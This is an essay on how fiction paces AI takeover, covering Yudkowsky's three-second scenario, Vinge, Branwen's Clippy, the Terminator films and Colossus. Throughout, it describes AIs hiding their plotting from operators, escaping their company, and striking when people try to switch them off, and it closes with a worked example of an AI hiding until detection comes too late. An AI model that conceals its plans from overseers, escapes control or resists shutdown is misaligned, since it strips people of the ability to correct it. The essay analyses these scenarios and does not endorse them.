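He was more confident about the ending than about the steps leading to it. An AI might skip some of them, or make a clumsy early escape that people catch, though he thought this unlikely. He called the three-second ending a lower bound on how badly humans should expect to lose. If a person can think of a plan that works that quickly, a far more capable AI should find one at least as good.

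In this account, the takeover is all but decided during the doomed week, and the three seconds in which people die are its aftermath. Nobody notices until about a week after the point when nothing can help. People could have acted earlier, while the AI was plotting openly, but Yudkowsky expected the operators to find reasons to carry on and, when the plotting stopped, to conclude that their training had worked. Tallinn accepted that the outcome was practically settled once the AI had started hiding, and wanted to look more closely at how it would get from plotting openly to hiding, which a novelist would probably want to explore too.

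### Why this defeats a plot

Hitchcock's advice was to tell the audience about the bomb before it explodes. That works badly here, because the audience would also learn that the bomb is almost certain to go off. Suppose a film reveals the danger at the start of the doomed week, and viewers accept that the catastrophe is 99.999% likely. In Ely and colleagues' model, that leaves about 0.00002 of uncertainty to resolve. Spread evenly over a hundred periods, it produces a total suspense of about 0.045, compared with 7.1 for a story that starts at even odds. These figures are only an illustration, and viewers used to Hollywood endings might still expect a rescue and feel suspense because they had misunderstood the situation.

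The characters have no relevant decisions to make either, because nothing they do affects the takeover. They can still marry, resign or quarrel during their last week, and a writer could make that into the kind of tragedy Lessing defended, in which the audience foresees the disaster from the start. The takeover also leaves no room for a second act, since people who die within three seconds of the first sign of trouble don't have time for even one of Thompson's turning points.

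These takeovers are hard to dramatize because they are secret as well as fast. Yudkowsky's AI tries to keep people from noticing that anything is wrong while they can still oppose it, which makes its plan likely to succeed but removes the conflict from the story. He remarked that a halfway sensible AI would avoid starting a film plot in which human heroes might stop it.

Even a few minutes' warning can give a film enough to dramatize. Kathryn Bigelow's nuclear war film *A House of Dynamite* covers the 18 minutes after someone launches a missile at the United States, showing them three times from different viewpoints (DiLillo, *A HOUSE OF DYNAMITE Ending Explained*, 2025). It stops before the missile lands. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A radical act of cinematic restraint* (2025) defends that ending because "total destruction cannot produce narrative", and cites the historian Paul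 Boyer's view that the only adequate depiction of nuclear war would be two hours of blank screen. Bigelow could still fill a feature film because her characters know the missile is coming and have 18 minutes to respond. Yudkowsky's three seconds would give characters no time to act, and showing them from three viewpoints would fill only nine seconds.

### Seconds from the machine's side

A writer can fit more story into a few seconds by following a character who thinks much faster than people do. Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) does this in its prologue. Researchers from a human colony build computers by following instructions in a data archive that had been lost for perhaps five billion years. An ancient, hostile intelligence, which Vinge calls a Power, comes back to life in their network. Six months and then a year go by in five words. Later, each hour is longer for the Power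 than all the time before it, and eventually the same is true of each second.

The researchers have secretly loaded something from the archive onto a frigate. The Power discovers this while the ship is leaving, and soon only three seconds remain before the frigate can make its first jump to safety. Vinge describes those three seconds in about 330 words, which take about 80 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, more than 25 times as long as the events themselves. At the average pace Underwood measured in modern novels, 330 words would cover about forty minutes.

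Genette's closest example of such slow motion relied on memories and other insertions, but Vinge mostly fills the three seconds with action. The Power tries to make contact, gets no answer, searches for a way into the ship's computers, finds one with milliseconds to spare and cancels the jump. It then discovers that the drive is already committed to the jump, so cancelling it will destroy the ship and whatever it is carrying. The people on the bridge have time only to widen their eyes and begin to scream.

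So the passage has a goal, obstacles and a reversal, but it is the machine that pursues the goal and meets the obstacles and the reversal. The passage also needs a machine that can fail. The Power has overlooked the cargo, has no weapon that can reach the frigate, and must wait for light to travel between them. Yudkowsky's AI, which has already dealt with every foreseeable risk, would give a writer much less material.

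In a working note in an annotated edition, Vinge complained about having to write from the point of view of the Blight, the novel's name for the Power, and added "too bad!" The planning notes for the scene describe the frigate's explosion as "slow and fast".

This method takes up only the prologue. A second ship escapes, and the rest of the novel follows characters who act at human speed. EBSCO's *A Fire upon the Deep*, a plot summary, dates the action to the years 52089 to 52091, so roughly two years of story follow an opening that ends in seconds. The SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes the plot as converging quests for a countermeasure to the Power. The heroes eventually save the galaxy. The prologue shows in detail the kind of takeover that the *Terminator* films cover in a few lines of backstory about Skynet, the computer that starts their war.

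Vinge also limited what the Power could do. In the novel's galaxy, the laws of physics vary by region, and so do the possible levels of technology and intelligence. In an interview with Norwescon, a science-fiction convention, Vinge said these "zones of thought" were "just a fiction to make these stories possible".

### A takeover told in lengthening units

Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) is a short story about a research program that becomes superhuman and destroys humanity. Its headings are units of time that run from "1 Second" through a minute, an hour, a day, a week and a month to "1 Century". Reading it aloud takes about 65 minutes.

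Under "1 Second", a researcher at an imaginary technology company starts an experiment and goes out to the bars, and little else happens. The length of that part comes from explaining how the program works and which rules the company is avoiding, unlike the length of Vinge's three seconds. By the end of the first day, the program has copied itself out of the company while the researcher sleeps.

Most of the text comes under "1 Week", which Branwen divides into days, even though the program, now called Clippy, grows so quickly that its copies learn from up to 31.7 years of simulated experience every second. On Monday, a government AI works out what is happening and tells its overseers to push the big red button. They have no authority to push it, so they run the analysis again to rule out a false alarm. A few people understand the danger on Wednesday, and on Thursday parts of the internet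 shut down under old plans, but too late. People therefore have hours or days to intervene, and they waste them. Branwen replaces the missing human plot with a comedy about procedure and regularly returns to the researcher, who is pleased about a conference acceptance and then spends his time arguing on social media.

Branwen also has to give his AI a reason to act where people might see it. Clippy calculates that a stealthy approach over years or even decades would give it better odds if nobody had noticed its escape. It believes nobody has, but it cannot be completely sure, and with so much at stake it chooses speed. The narrator calls this the biggest mistake it would ever make. If Clippy had known how little attention people were paying, it could have waited, as Yudkowsky's AI does, and the story would have had far fewer events.

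The headings "1 Year", "1 Decade" and "1 Century" have no text beneath them, which suggests that nobody is left to write about.

In the introduction to *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Branwen says the story is meant to help readers imagine a very fast takeoff using only known kinds of machine learning. The introduction doesn't mention suspense, and the story sacrifices some clarity to technical detail. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter who already knew most of its ideas found it tough to follow and couldn't work out how the original program was built. Others admired it, and one found the gradual change of the program's name to Clippy chilling. Despite the aim of making extreme speed imaginable, most of the story covers a week, which is within the usual range for fictional catastrophes.

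### Ending on the event

A story can also stop as soon as the takeover happens. In Fredric Brown's *Answer* (1954), an engineer connects the computers of ninety-six billion planets into a single machine. A colleague asks it whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," it replies. The engineer leaps for the switch, and lightning from a clear sky kills him and fuses the switch shut.

Brown's story is about 250 words long, and only 31 of them come after the machine's reply. Nearly everything before the reply is ceremony, which leads the reader to expect something important without saying what. Brown relies on surprise, which even Hitchcock allowed in a story with a twist ending.

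Even so, Brown includes a tiny plot. Dwar Ev understands the danger, decides to act, and fails, all in the time it takes to jump at a switch. He gets this chance only because the machine's answer reveals the danger. A dull answer would have made Dwar Ev less likely to try to switch the machine off, but it would have left the story without an ending.

This seems hard to do at greater length. A novelist who kept the same ending would need another subject for the preceding three hundred pages, and the takeover would be a shock at the end of a book about something else. Telling a real story in 300 to 500 words is also remarkably difficult, according to the writer David Drake, who says in a preface to Brown's *Answer* that his attempts to imitate it all failed.

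### Slowing the machine down

Yudkowsky faced the problem himself in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Most of the book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but its second part tells the story of Sable, an AI built by a fictional company, Galvanic.

Sable could easily have been too fast to follow. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's arithmetic for a single sixteen-hour run on 200,000 processors. Sable reasons in vectors (long lists of numbers) and produces more than a trillion of them. If each were worth one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about fourteen thousand years to get through them.

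*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, in the book's online supplement, explains that the story was meant to depict "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" from among those the authors found plausible. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have jumped from the opening of Chapter 7 straight to the events of Chapter 9, with no struggle in between. The supplement compares such a jump to the news of the atomic bomb on 6 August 1945. The authors thought that real events can move that abruptly, but that the jump would have felt less plausible in fiction.

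This is unusually direct evidence of writers changing a catastrophe's timescale to suit a story. In 2021 Yudkowsky had described people dying within seconds of the first sign of trouble, but four years later he and Soares slowed the lead-up. Their stated reason was that readers would find a sudden leap hard to believe, not that it would lack suspense. They were also writing to persuade, and a slower Sable may have helped their argument, since readers who accept that people would lose to a relatively slow AI have little reason to think they would do better against a fast one.

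*Why did you pick this setup?* describes the story's opening as "plausible and easy to write", and the finished story as "more plausible, and thus less realistic" than the strange and messy future its authors expect. It also lists openings that were not used. In one, AI spreads slowly through the economy, people patch each problem as it arises, and nothing dramatic happens until an ordinary Tuesday, when the AIs become capable of pushing humanity aside if they act together. Nobody would notice anything on that Tuesday, which may be one reason this opening is harder to write.

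They did not soften the ending in the same way. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* presents Chapter 9 as their best guess about what is physically possible. However, they do not treat the path to that ending as a forecast. According to *Resources for Part II*, the scenario is one of many, and the outcome may be more predictable than the route to it.

80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) introduces a video version of the story by AI in Context, the careers charity's video project. AI in Context had 40 minutes to cover both the story and the book's main arguments, so it simplified the story further, cutting or simplifying several plot points.

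### Whether such speed is possible

Many people doubt that any AI could do this, mainly because fast thinking does not speed up the physical world. Chemical reactions, building machines and running experiments all take time. The three-second ending also depends on a technology that nobody has made, and *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether it is a serious threat or a dead end. If the first working version required a long series of slow and expensive steps, an AI could hardly surprise people with it overnight.

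Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of this in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* Minds that think a thousand times faster than people would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They give the example of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel by horse and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

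They still think the limit is weaker than it looks. A better thinker can learn more from existing data, replace a slow test with a quick one, run many tests at once, or build something that will work whichever theory is true. One of their examples is the Human Genome Project, which was scheduled to take fifteen years but finished in thirteen, after improved methods let it map most of the genome in the last two. This shows people removing a bottleneck, but the project still took far longer than a weekend.

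Little existing research could settle the matter. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated AI research. But hardly anyone has worked out how long a particular technology would then take to develop. The only public example it found was Damon Binder's analysis of energy production, which concluded that a minimal solar power system built by plentiful robot labour could double in size in a matter of weeks.

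Slow construction would not necessarily make for a better story, however. Yudkowsky's AI can take as long as it needs to prepare, provided that nobody notices. If building the technology took five years, the hidden phase would last five years and the final attack could still take seconds. Slow construction restores a plot only if the work is hard to hide, so that somebody has a chance to discover it.

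*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) disputes the sharp line that Yudkowsky and Soares draw between the time before an AI can defeat humanity and the time after. Barnett and colleagues work at Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They see a long continuum between a powerless system and one that could easily take over, and they place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since nobody can simply switch the company off but it can't conquer the world either. They expect AI systems to spend time in that middle region, where people could observe problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer by comparing AIs to captive dragons, which will roast their owners once grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows how dragons mature, and that developers have made language models more controllable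 from one version to the next. If they are right, a real takeover would have a long second act.

Long stories about takeovers that last seconds are scarce, whether or not such takeovers are possible. If they are possible, storytellers have left out a real danger. If they are impossible, that is still a poor explanation for the scarcity, because catastrophes in science fiction have never had to be possible. Vinge's ships jump between the stars, and Brown's machine produces lightning without a cloud.

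The length of the existing works fits the pacing explanation better. Branwen lists nine other works of fiction about takeoff, and most are short, though Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* is a clear exception. A short story doesn't need a second act, and it can end before readers start to wonder what purpose the human characters serve. However, the list is only one writer's selection, and it covers takeoff more broadly than sudden takeover.

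## Post-apocalyptic stories that skip the defeat and tell the resistance

A writer who wants both a very fast takeover and a full-length plot can start the story after the machines have won, skipping their victory or reporting it in a few lines. Enough people survive to fight back. The machines then prove less capable than their victory suggested, and a long war supplies the plot.

The best-known example is James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984). Skynet, a computer network that runs American air defence, starts a nuclear war and then tries to kill the survivors. Decades later, a human resistance led by John Connor defeats it. As a last resort, Skynet sends a robot disguised as a man, the Terminator, back to 1984 to kill Connor's mother, Sarah, before she can have him. The resistance sends a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect her.

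### The chronology of *The Terminator*

Shmoop's study guide page *The Terminator Technology and Modernization Quotes* includes Reese's line to Sarah that Skynet "decided our fate in a microsecond". In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, begins to learn "at a geometric rate", and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, Skynet launches missiles at Russia, expecting Russia to fire back at the United States. Three billion people die that day, and the survivors are still fighting in 2029.

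| Part of the story | When it happens | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | 4 to 29 August 1997 | 25 days |
| First strike | 29 August 1997 | less than 22 hours |
| War with the survivors | 1997 to 2029 | about 32 years |
| Main action of the 1984 film | 1984 | about two days |

The takeoff figure is the least certain, because neither film makes clear how capable Skynet was when it went online or how far it had progressed by the end of the month. But its growth and attack are plainly fast, and only the aftermath is slow.

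Skynet gains control of the weapons and destroys the cities within a day, then spends decades trying to kill the survivors. If "takeover" means the whole struggle, one could fairly say that it lasted 32 years and failed, and that the strike was never decisive, since people win in 2029.

Very little of this war appears on screen. As Dirks describes in *Greatest Film Scenes*, the 1984 film opens in the ruins of Los Angeles in 2029, where huge machines hunt people. According to the title card that follows, the war "had raged for decades", but the final battle will take place in the present, "tonight". After that, the film presents the war only through Reese's descriptions and a few short scenes of the future.

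The film's turning points all occur during the chase in 1984. Behmard (2011), in *The Terminator (1984)*, times the plot of the 107-minute film. At about 17 minutes, Sarah sees a news report about the murder of another Sarah Connor. Just before 28 minutes, she realises that someone is killing the Sarah Connors in the telephone directory and that she is next. This is close to the half-hour that Thompson found for the first part of most Hollywood films.

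*Terminator 2* covers the war even more efficiently. Den of Geek's *The Brilliance of the Terminator 2* describes how the film cuts from children on swings in present-day Los Angeles to skeletons in a burnt-out car, leaving out the explosion between them. The audience sees a nuclear blast only later, in Sarah's nightmare. The opening introduces the dead, the machines, the resistance and its leader in less than five of the film's 137 minutes. If a film of that length spread its running time evenly over the years from 1997 to 2029, the first strike would last less than a second.

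So Cameron skips most of the war as well as the defeat. Time travel lets him replace the finished war with a chase whose outcome is still open. In the police interrogation quoted in Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)*, Reese explains that the resistance had smashed Skynet's defence grid. "We'd won," he says, and adds that killing Connor in 2029 would have made no difference. The audience learns how the war ended, but that result now depends on whether a waitress survives the next two days.

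The later films move the date of the strike but keep the long war. *Terminator 3* (2003) ends as the missiles launch, while *Terminator Salvation* (2009) takes place during the war, in 2018. According to the Den of Geek article, the first moments of *Terminator 2* have more emotional force than two hours of *Salvation*. That is one viewer's opinion of one film, but a war of several decades does not automatically provide a good plot, and a writer still has to find a few days of it worth showing.

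### Why the survivors stand a chance

Cameron had worked out this arrangement before he made the film. In his July 1982 treatment, a prose outline of the plot titled *Terminator*, Reese's account of the war takes up only about 170 words. The defeat of civilisation takes three words, "The cities fell". At the average pace that Underwood measured in modern novels, 170 words would cover about twenty minutes.

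The computer in the treatment controls nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but once the cities have fallen, it hunts the survivors with patrol machines and sends large groups to camps. Cameron does not explain why it stops using germs, which could presumably reach people patrols would miss. In the finished film, Reese adds that the machines kept some prisoners alive to load bodies. Shmoop finds it odd that they did not build other machines for the job. The camps make little sense as a method of extermination, but they give Connor people to free and lead.

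The speed of Skynet's attack also leaves it short of information. Reese tells the police that most records were lost in the war, so Skynet knew only Sarah's name and the city where she lived. The Terminator has to look her up in the telephone directory and kill every Sarah Connor in turn. The murders reach the evening news, which warns the right one. If Skynet had kept the city's records, the Terminator could have gone straight to her home, and the film would have ended within minutes.

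The rules of time travel further limit the stronger side. Only living tissue, or a machine covered in it, can make the journey, so the Terminator arrives without weapons from 2029. It has to rob a gun shop, and the fight takes place with shotguns, cars and homemade bombs, which Reese and Sarah can use too.

A more realistic reason for a long war is that, by destroying the world's cities, a computer would also destroy much of the industry it needs to build an army. Replacing the factories might take years, during which some people could hide and organise. *Terminator 2* gives Skynet a reason to strike before it is ready, since its operators are about to switch it off. Yudkowsky's AI avoids this position by staying hidden until it is almost sure to win. Skynet's war lasts as long as it does partly because people noticed the danger and provoked it into attacking early, although they were too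 late to stop it.

This explains the war's slow start better than it explains how Skynet goes on to fight. By 2029 Skynet can build robots that pass for human and send them through time, yet it is losing to people who live underground and eat rats. Cameron has been relaxed about such problems. He said that casting Arnold Schwarzenegger as a machine that is supposed to blend into a crowd "made no sense whatsoever", but that audiences don't mind what is unlikely if they like what they are seeing. Audiences seem to have been equally forgiving about the war.

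### The same pattern in other works

Other writers have used the pattern in several forms:

- In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep most people asleep in a simulated world and draw power from their bodies.
- In the *Battlestar Galactica* that became a series in 2004, robots called Cylons destroy the planets where humanity lives, and a fleet of survivors flees.
- In Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* (2011), an AI called Archos turns the world's cars, household robots and other machines against people.
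- In the game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), war machines that can copy themselves stop obeying orders and consume all living things as fuel.
- *Reign of Steel* (1997), by David Pulver, is a setting for a tabletop role-playing game. Its players are people in a world that eighteen AIs have divided among themselves.

In the table, "defeat" means the collapse of organised human power, even where people later recover. Several of the durations are approximate.

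| Work | Time to defeat | Length of resistance | Share of the telling | Reason anyone survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2* | Less than a day | About 32 years | A few lines for the defeat, a few short scenes for the war, and the rest for chases in the past | Skynet relies on patrols and camps, and keeps some people as labour |
| *The Matrix* | Not stated | Up to two centuries, as far as the rebels know | A short speech for the defeat and nearly all the rest for the rebels | The machines need human bodies for power |
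| *Battlestar Galactica* | About a day | Several years of flight | Much of an opening miniseries for the attack, then four seasons for the flight | An old warship without networked computers escapes the Cylons' sabotage |
| *Robopocalypse* | Almost immediate, after about a year of preparation | Nearly three years | Two of five parts for the build-up and collapse, three for survival and war | Machines cope badly with rough country, and some robots join the human side |
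| *Horizon Zero Dawn* | A little over a year | The same year, with no hope of victory | Recordings and documents for the defeat, and the main action for events almost a thousand years later | Almost nobody does, but an automated system later grows new people |
| *Reign of Steel* | About six years | Ten years by the time play begins | Background history for the defeat, and play for the resistance | The AIs disagree about what to do with people |

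These works cannot show how common the pattern is, because it is easy to pick examples that fit. But speed alone probably doesn't explain why writers skip the defeat, since the one in *Reign of Steel* takes six years, long enough for a plot. An AI in Manila becomes self-aware in March 2031, wakes a dozen others, and secretly releases engineered diseases. The AIs then offer cures for some of their own plagues to persuade governments to give them more resources. As workers and soldiers die, people build automated factories and weapons to replace them. The AIs begin open war in 2034 and win by about 2037.

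Pulver treats the first three years as history, though a novelist could easily make a medical thriller out of them. This is probably because players need something they can still influence, and nobody in 2047 can change the result of a war that ended ten years earlier. The outcome of the open war was never in much doubt even while it lasted, so in Ely and colleagues' model it would create almost no suspense, however long it took.

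The population figures in *Reign of Steel* also show the machines slowing down. Its AIs use disease where Skynet uses patrols, and by the winter of 2033 about two-thirds of humanity is dead. The war leaves some 40 million people alive in 2037, and ten years later 31 million remain. The machines killed most of the human race in under three years, then took a decade to reduce the survivors by less than a quarter. If that average rate continued, the last people would die in about 2081, giving players another 34 years to resist.

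Pulver gives a political reason for the change. Some of the AIs want to exterminate people, some want slaves, and the one in London ignores anyone who does not bother it. Several secretly help human fighters in a rival's territory. The explanation in *The Matrix* is weaker. A human body cannot give out more energy than its food contains, so machines that could grow or make the food would get more energy by burning it. But the plot depends on people staying alive, and using them as a power source gives the machines a motive to keep billions of them.

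*The Matrix* also has a longer aftermath than is usual for fictional catastrophes. The rebels think they are living in about 2199, some two centuries after people first built AI. The film treats those two centuries as background and follows one man through a far shorter period near the end of them. An aftermath can apparently last as long as a writer wants, provided the period the characters live through is short enough for the audience to follow.

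*Battlestar Galactica* departs from the pattern by showing the defeat at some length. Its writers could do this because they followed people who might escape, whose fate was still open after their planets were lost. Wilson reveals even more of the outcome in *Robopocalypse*, which begins just after people have won. A soldier then compiles the story of the war from records that the enemy kept. Readers know from the start that humanity will survive, but not how, or which characters will live.

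### When humanity does lose

*Horizon Zero Dawn* is a partial exception, since nobody stops the machines in time. After a swarm of war machines stops responding to commands, the engineer Elisabet Sobeck calculates that people cannot break its codes before it destroys all life on Earth. Governments tell soldiers and civilians to hold out while scientists finish a secret weapon, but the scientists are actually building an automated system that will keep working on the codes after everyone is dead, shut the machines down, restore plants and animals, and raise a new human population from stored cells.

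The resistance therefore lasts only as long as the defeat, and its purpose is to delay it. The player learns this slowly through Aloy, a hunter who lives almost a thousand years later and finds messages in the ruins. Her world is full of animal-like machines, and she does not know where they or her own people came from. The extinction of humanity thus becomes the solution to a mystery, and the player wonders what happened in the past instead of what will happen next.

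The game also adds a present threat to the mystery. Part of the automated system has turned against its purpose and is trying to wipe out life again, and Aloy can prevent it. The player fights only in this second catastrophe and not in the first, which people could not stop.

In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), three military supercomputers join to form a single machine, AM, which kills everyone except five people. It makes them almost immortal and tortures them underground for 109 years. Like Cameron, Ellison passes quickly over the war, but no resistance follows. AM can reshape the prisoners' bodies and control everything around them, so they have no hope of defeating it.

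Whether the prisoners can die remains open. Near the end the narrator, Ted, kills the other four with one prisoner's help before AM can intervene. AM then turns him into a soft, mouthless creature that cannot harm itself. Ellison gets his plot from a single mistake by an otherwise overwhelming machine, much as Vinge does with the cargo on the frigate. He also needs survivors, because without them the story would have no narrator. AM keeps its five prisoners because it hates people and wants someone to punish. The story is therefore only a partial exception, although humanity's defeat is as complete as in anything by Yudkowsky.

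Ellison had to sustain the story of five people with no hope of escape for only the length of a short story. A novel about them would have more trouble holding the reader's interest, unless most of that interest came from their relationships with one another.

### The dispute over *Terminator* as a comparison

Journalists often compare real concerns about AI to *Terminator*, and many people who work on those concerns dislike the comparison. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that the risk does not look much like the film, and that stories about robots coming to loathe people and shooting them had damaged work on the risk. In 2018, the writer and podcaster Sam Harris called the idea of spontaneously malicious machines "a cartoon fear". His guest, Yudkowsky, complained about reporters who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has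 objected that such films do not fit what is known about how people build AI systems.

A pseudonymous writer, skluug, defended comparing AI risk to *Terminator* in a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Skluug reduces the real-world worry to two claims that are also the film's premise: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. The time-travelling assassin is unrealistic, but skluug thinks people who ask whether AI risk is like the film are asking about the machines that exterminate humanity.

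The complaint about hatred also misdescribes the plot, because Skynet doesn't hate humanity in either film. In the first, it sees all people as a threat, and in the second, it fights back when they try to switch it off. Skluug identifies this as instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to protect themselves and remove obstacles. This part of the defence is convincing because the films' dialogue supports it.

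Another disagreement concerns a Vox article by Dylan Matthews, which contrasted *Terminator* with two scenarios by Christiano. In one of them, AI systems seek influence until human control breaks down. Matthews seemed to take "influence" to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that it included control of the military, and he partly accepted the comparison, saying that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

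Skluug concedes that *Terminator* hardly tries to portray superintelligence. Skynet never does anything especially clever, such as inventing a technology that leaves people helpless, and the war is "a broadly fair fight". Skluug suggests that this is because there would be no film if people had no chance, and considers the film otherwise fairly faithful to a fast takeoff by a single system. If the lack of superintelligence is a serious objection, skluug argues, critics should say the real danger is worse than *Terminator* rather than unlike it.

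Two decades earlier, in a footnote to *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) had called the probability that roughly human-level robots would exterminate humanity in a conventional war "extremely small", though he noted that the idea was common in the media. He gave no argument for this there, but elsewhere in the paper he listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the more likely causes of human extinction, because its intellectual advantage might give it the power to kill everyone. An AI with that advantage would have little reason to fight on equal terms.

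The footnote applies best to the decades of patrols and gun battles in the middle of *Terminator*'s chronology, and less well to the start, when Skynet uses nuclear weapons, or the end, when people win. The critics and skluug could both be right about different parts of that chronology. Some researchers fear something close to the events of August 1997, when a military computer improves within weeks and attacks within hours of an attempt to switch it off. The war of 2029 is much less like what they fear. A viewer who took the war as a guide might expect people to have thirty years to organise after an AI turned on them, rather than the roughly three seconds they would have in Yudkowsky's account.

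## Ticking-clock plots and the window for human intervention

A deadline can give even an instantaneous catastrophe a plot. The writer decides when the disaster will happen, lets the characters find out, and gives them something to do before then. In Hitchcock's example, two people talk at a table without knowing there is a bomb under it. If they knew there was a bomb and had fifteen minutes to find and defuse it, the scene would have a deadline as well as suspense.

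### Tick and tock

In *The Sense of an Ending*, lectures first published in 1967, the critic Frank Kermode (2000) uses a clock to explain why stories need endings. People say that a clock goes "tick-tock", but they supply the difference between the two sounds themselves. They hear tick as a beginning and tock as an end, which gives the interval between them a shape. Kermode cites experiments in which listeners could accurately reproduce the interval within each pair of sounds but could not grasp the interval between pairs, even when it never varied.

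Kermode used a clock's tick-tock as a model of plot. Between tick and tock, the expected end gives meaning to everything before it, whereas between tock and the next tick, events merely follow one another. He borrowed two Greek words from theologians to describe this difference, using *chronos* for passing time and *kairos* for a moment that gets its significance from its relation to the end. He found the distinction useful even though he accepted that the biblical scholar James Barr had cast serious doubt on whether the New Testament uses the words this way. An hour in a traffic jam is normally *chronos*, but it becomes *kairos* for a driver who has the only key to a bomb that will explode at noon.

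Kermode thought that the writer of a thousand-page novel needs many devices to keep readers expecting the end. A deadline is one of the easiest, because every delay uses up part of a known amount of time. It fixes how much time passes in the story, but not how long the telling takes. In Christopher Marlowe's *Doctor Faustus*, the devil will come for Faustus at midnight, and the hour from eleven to twelve takes only fifty lines. Kermode remarked that a modern novelist would be uneasy about the mismatch.

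Frank Kermode thought that people no longer live in a world where a historical "tick", or beginning, is sure to lead to a definite "tock", or end, but the characters in a deadline plot do.

### What the deadline assumes

A typical deadline plot about AI makes five assumptions:

- Somebody notices the danger in time.
- The characters know how much time is left.
- A remedy exists.
- Somebody is able and willing to apply it.
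- The remedy works until the last moment.

All five hold in *WarGames* (1983). David Lightman, a teenager who thinks he has broken into a games company's computer, starts a game of "global thermonuclear war" with the machine that controls American missiles. No one had told the defence network that they were just "playing", as the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED puts it in a history of film computers. The computer tells David that it will launch in 28 hours. Officers can't unplug it, because the missile silos would treat a shutdown as the destruction of headquarters and fire. David and the machine's designer instead get it to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It draws the same conclusion about nuclear war at the last moment, after it has started working out the launch code.

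In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), the AI Ultron attacks its makers on the night it wakes, so they notice the threat at once. It later lifts a city into the sky to drop it, and the city's height serves as the ticking clock. The impact would kill thousands of people if the city fell from a low height, and everyone on Earth if it fell from high enough. The heroes want time to evacuate the city, but the longer they take, the worse the impact would be. This is more realistic than a bomb timer, since delay in a real emergency usually does harm well before the worst outcome.

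The last two *Mission: Impossible* films, *Dead Reckoning* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), spread one deadline plot over about five and a half hours. An AI called the Entity has escaped into the world's computer networks. In the second film it takes over nuclear arsenals one country at a time, so the characters can count how many are left. To stop it, the heroes need its original source code, which is in a sunken submarine, and by the end of the first film they have only the key. At the climax, one of them has to pull out a storage drive within a fraction of a second to trap the Entity inside. The trap works because the Entity must move to a protected vault to survive the nuclear war it is about to start. Like Vinge's Power, it is overwhelmingly strong but has one practical need that people can exploit.

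*Mercy* (2026) has a stricter deadline and a smaller danger. An AI judge gives a detective 90 minutes to prove that he did not murder his wife, or he will die. The film lasts about 100 minutes, so it runs close to real time. The judge also displays a running estimate of the probability that he is guilty, which is similar to μ in Ely and colleagues' model. But the judge is doing the job the law gave it, so *Mercy* is an example of a deadline, not a takeover.

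### Windows that were never open

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) breaks the third assumption. The United States gives a computer control of its nuclear weapons and seals it inside a mountain with its own power supply to keep enemies from tampering with it, which also locks out its designers. Soon after they switch it on, Colossus joins forces with a Soviet counterpart and threatens to launch missiles if people disobey. Everyone notices the danger quickly, but no one could stop Colossus once it was switched on.

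The characters in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* don't know that the window for intervention has already closed, so the film still has a plot. Charles Forbin, the chief designer, and his colleagues try to overload the machine and secretly disable its missiles. Colossus finds out and punishes them with executions and nuclear explosions. A film can therefore hold an audience's attention throughout even though the window is closed, as long as the audience thinks it might be open.

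In *Terminator 3* (2003), John Connor and Kate Brewster spend the last part of the film racing to prevent a nuclear attack that can no longer be stopped. The Terminator tells them that the missiles will launch at 6:18 that evening. They hurry to a bunker in the mountains to destroy Skynet's central computer, but there isn't one, because Skynet is software running on machines all over the world. The bunker is a fallout shelter, and Kate's father has sent them there to survive. The window for intervention had closed by the time the military gave Skynet control of its systems earlier that day, hoping to stop a computer virus that Skynet itself had created.

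### The condition for a real window

People can prevent a catastrophe only if they notice it early enough to decide what to do and then finish doing it:

point of no return − detection > time to decide + time to act

Suppose an AI system starts copying itself to outside computers on day 0, and its operators notice on day 3. They and the government take five days to agree on a response, and shutting down the copies takes ten more. They finish on day 18, four days too late, because the point of no return was day 14. The response took 15 days, but only 11 were left when the operators noticed the copying.

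The table changes one part of this invented case at a time.

| Change | Detected | Time to decide | Time to act | Finished | Result, if day 14 is too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 3 | 5 days | 10 days | Day 18 | Four days late |
| Operators notice immediately | Day 0 | 5 days | 10 days | Day 15 | One day late |
| They decide in a day | Day 3 | 1 day | 10 days | Day 14 | Just too late |
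| They have agreed on a plan in advance | Day 3 | 0 days | 10 days | Day 13 | One day to spare |
| The AI hides until day 10 | Day 10 | 5 days | 10 days | Day 25 | Eleven days late |

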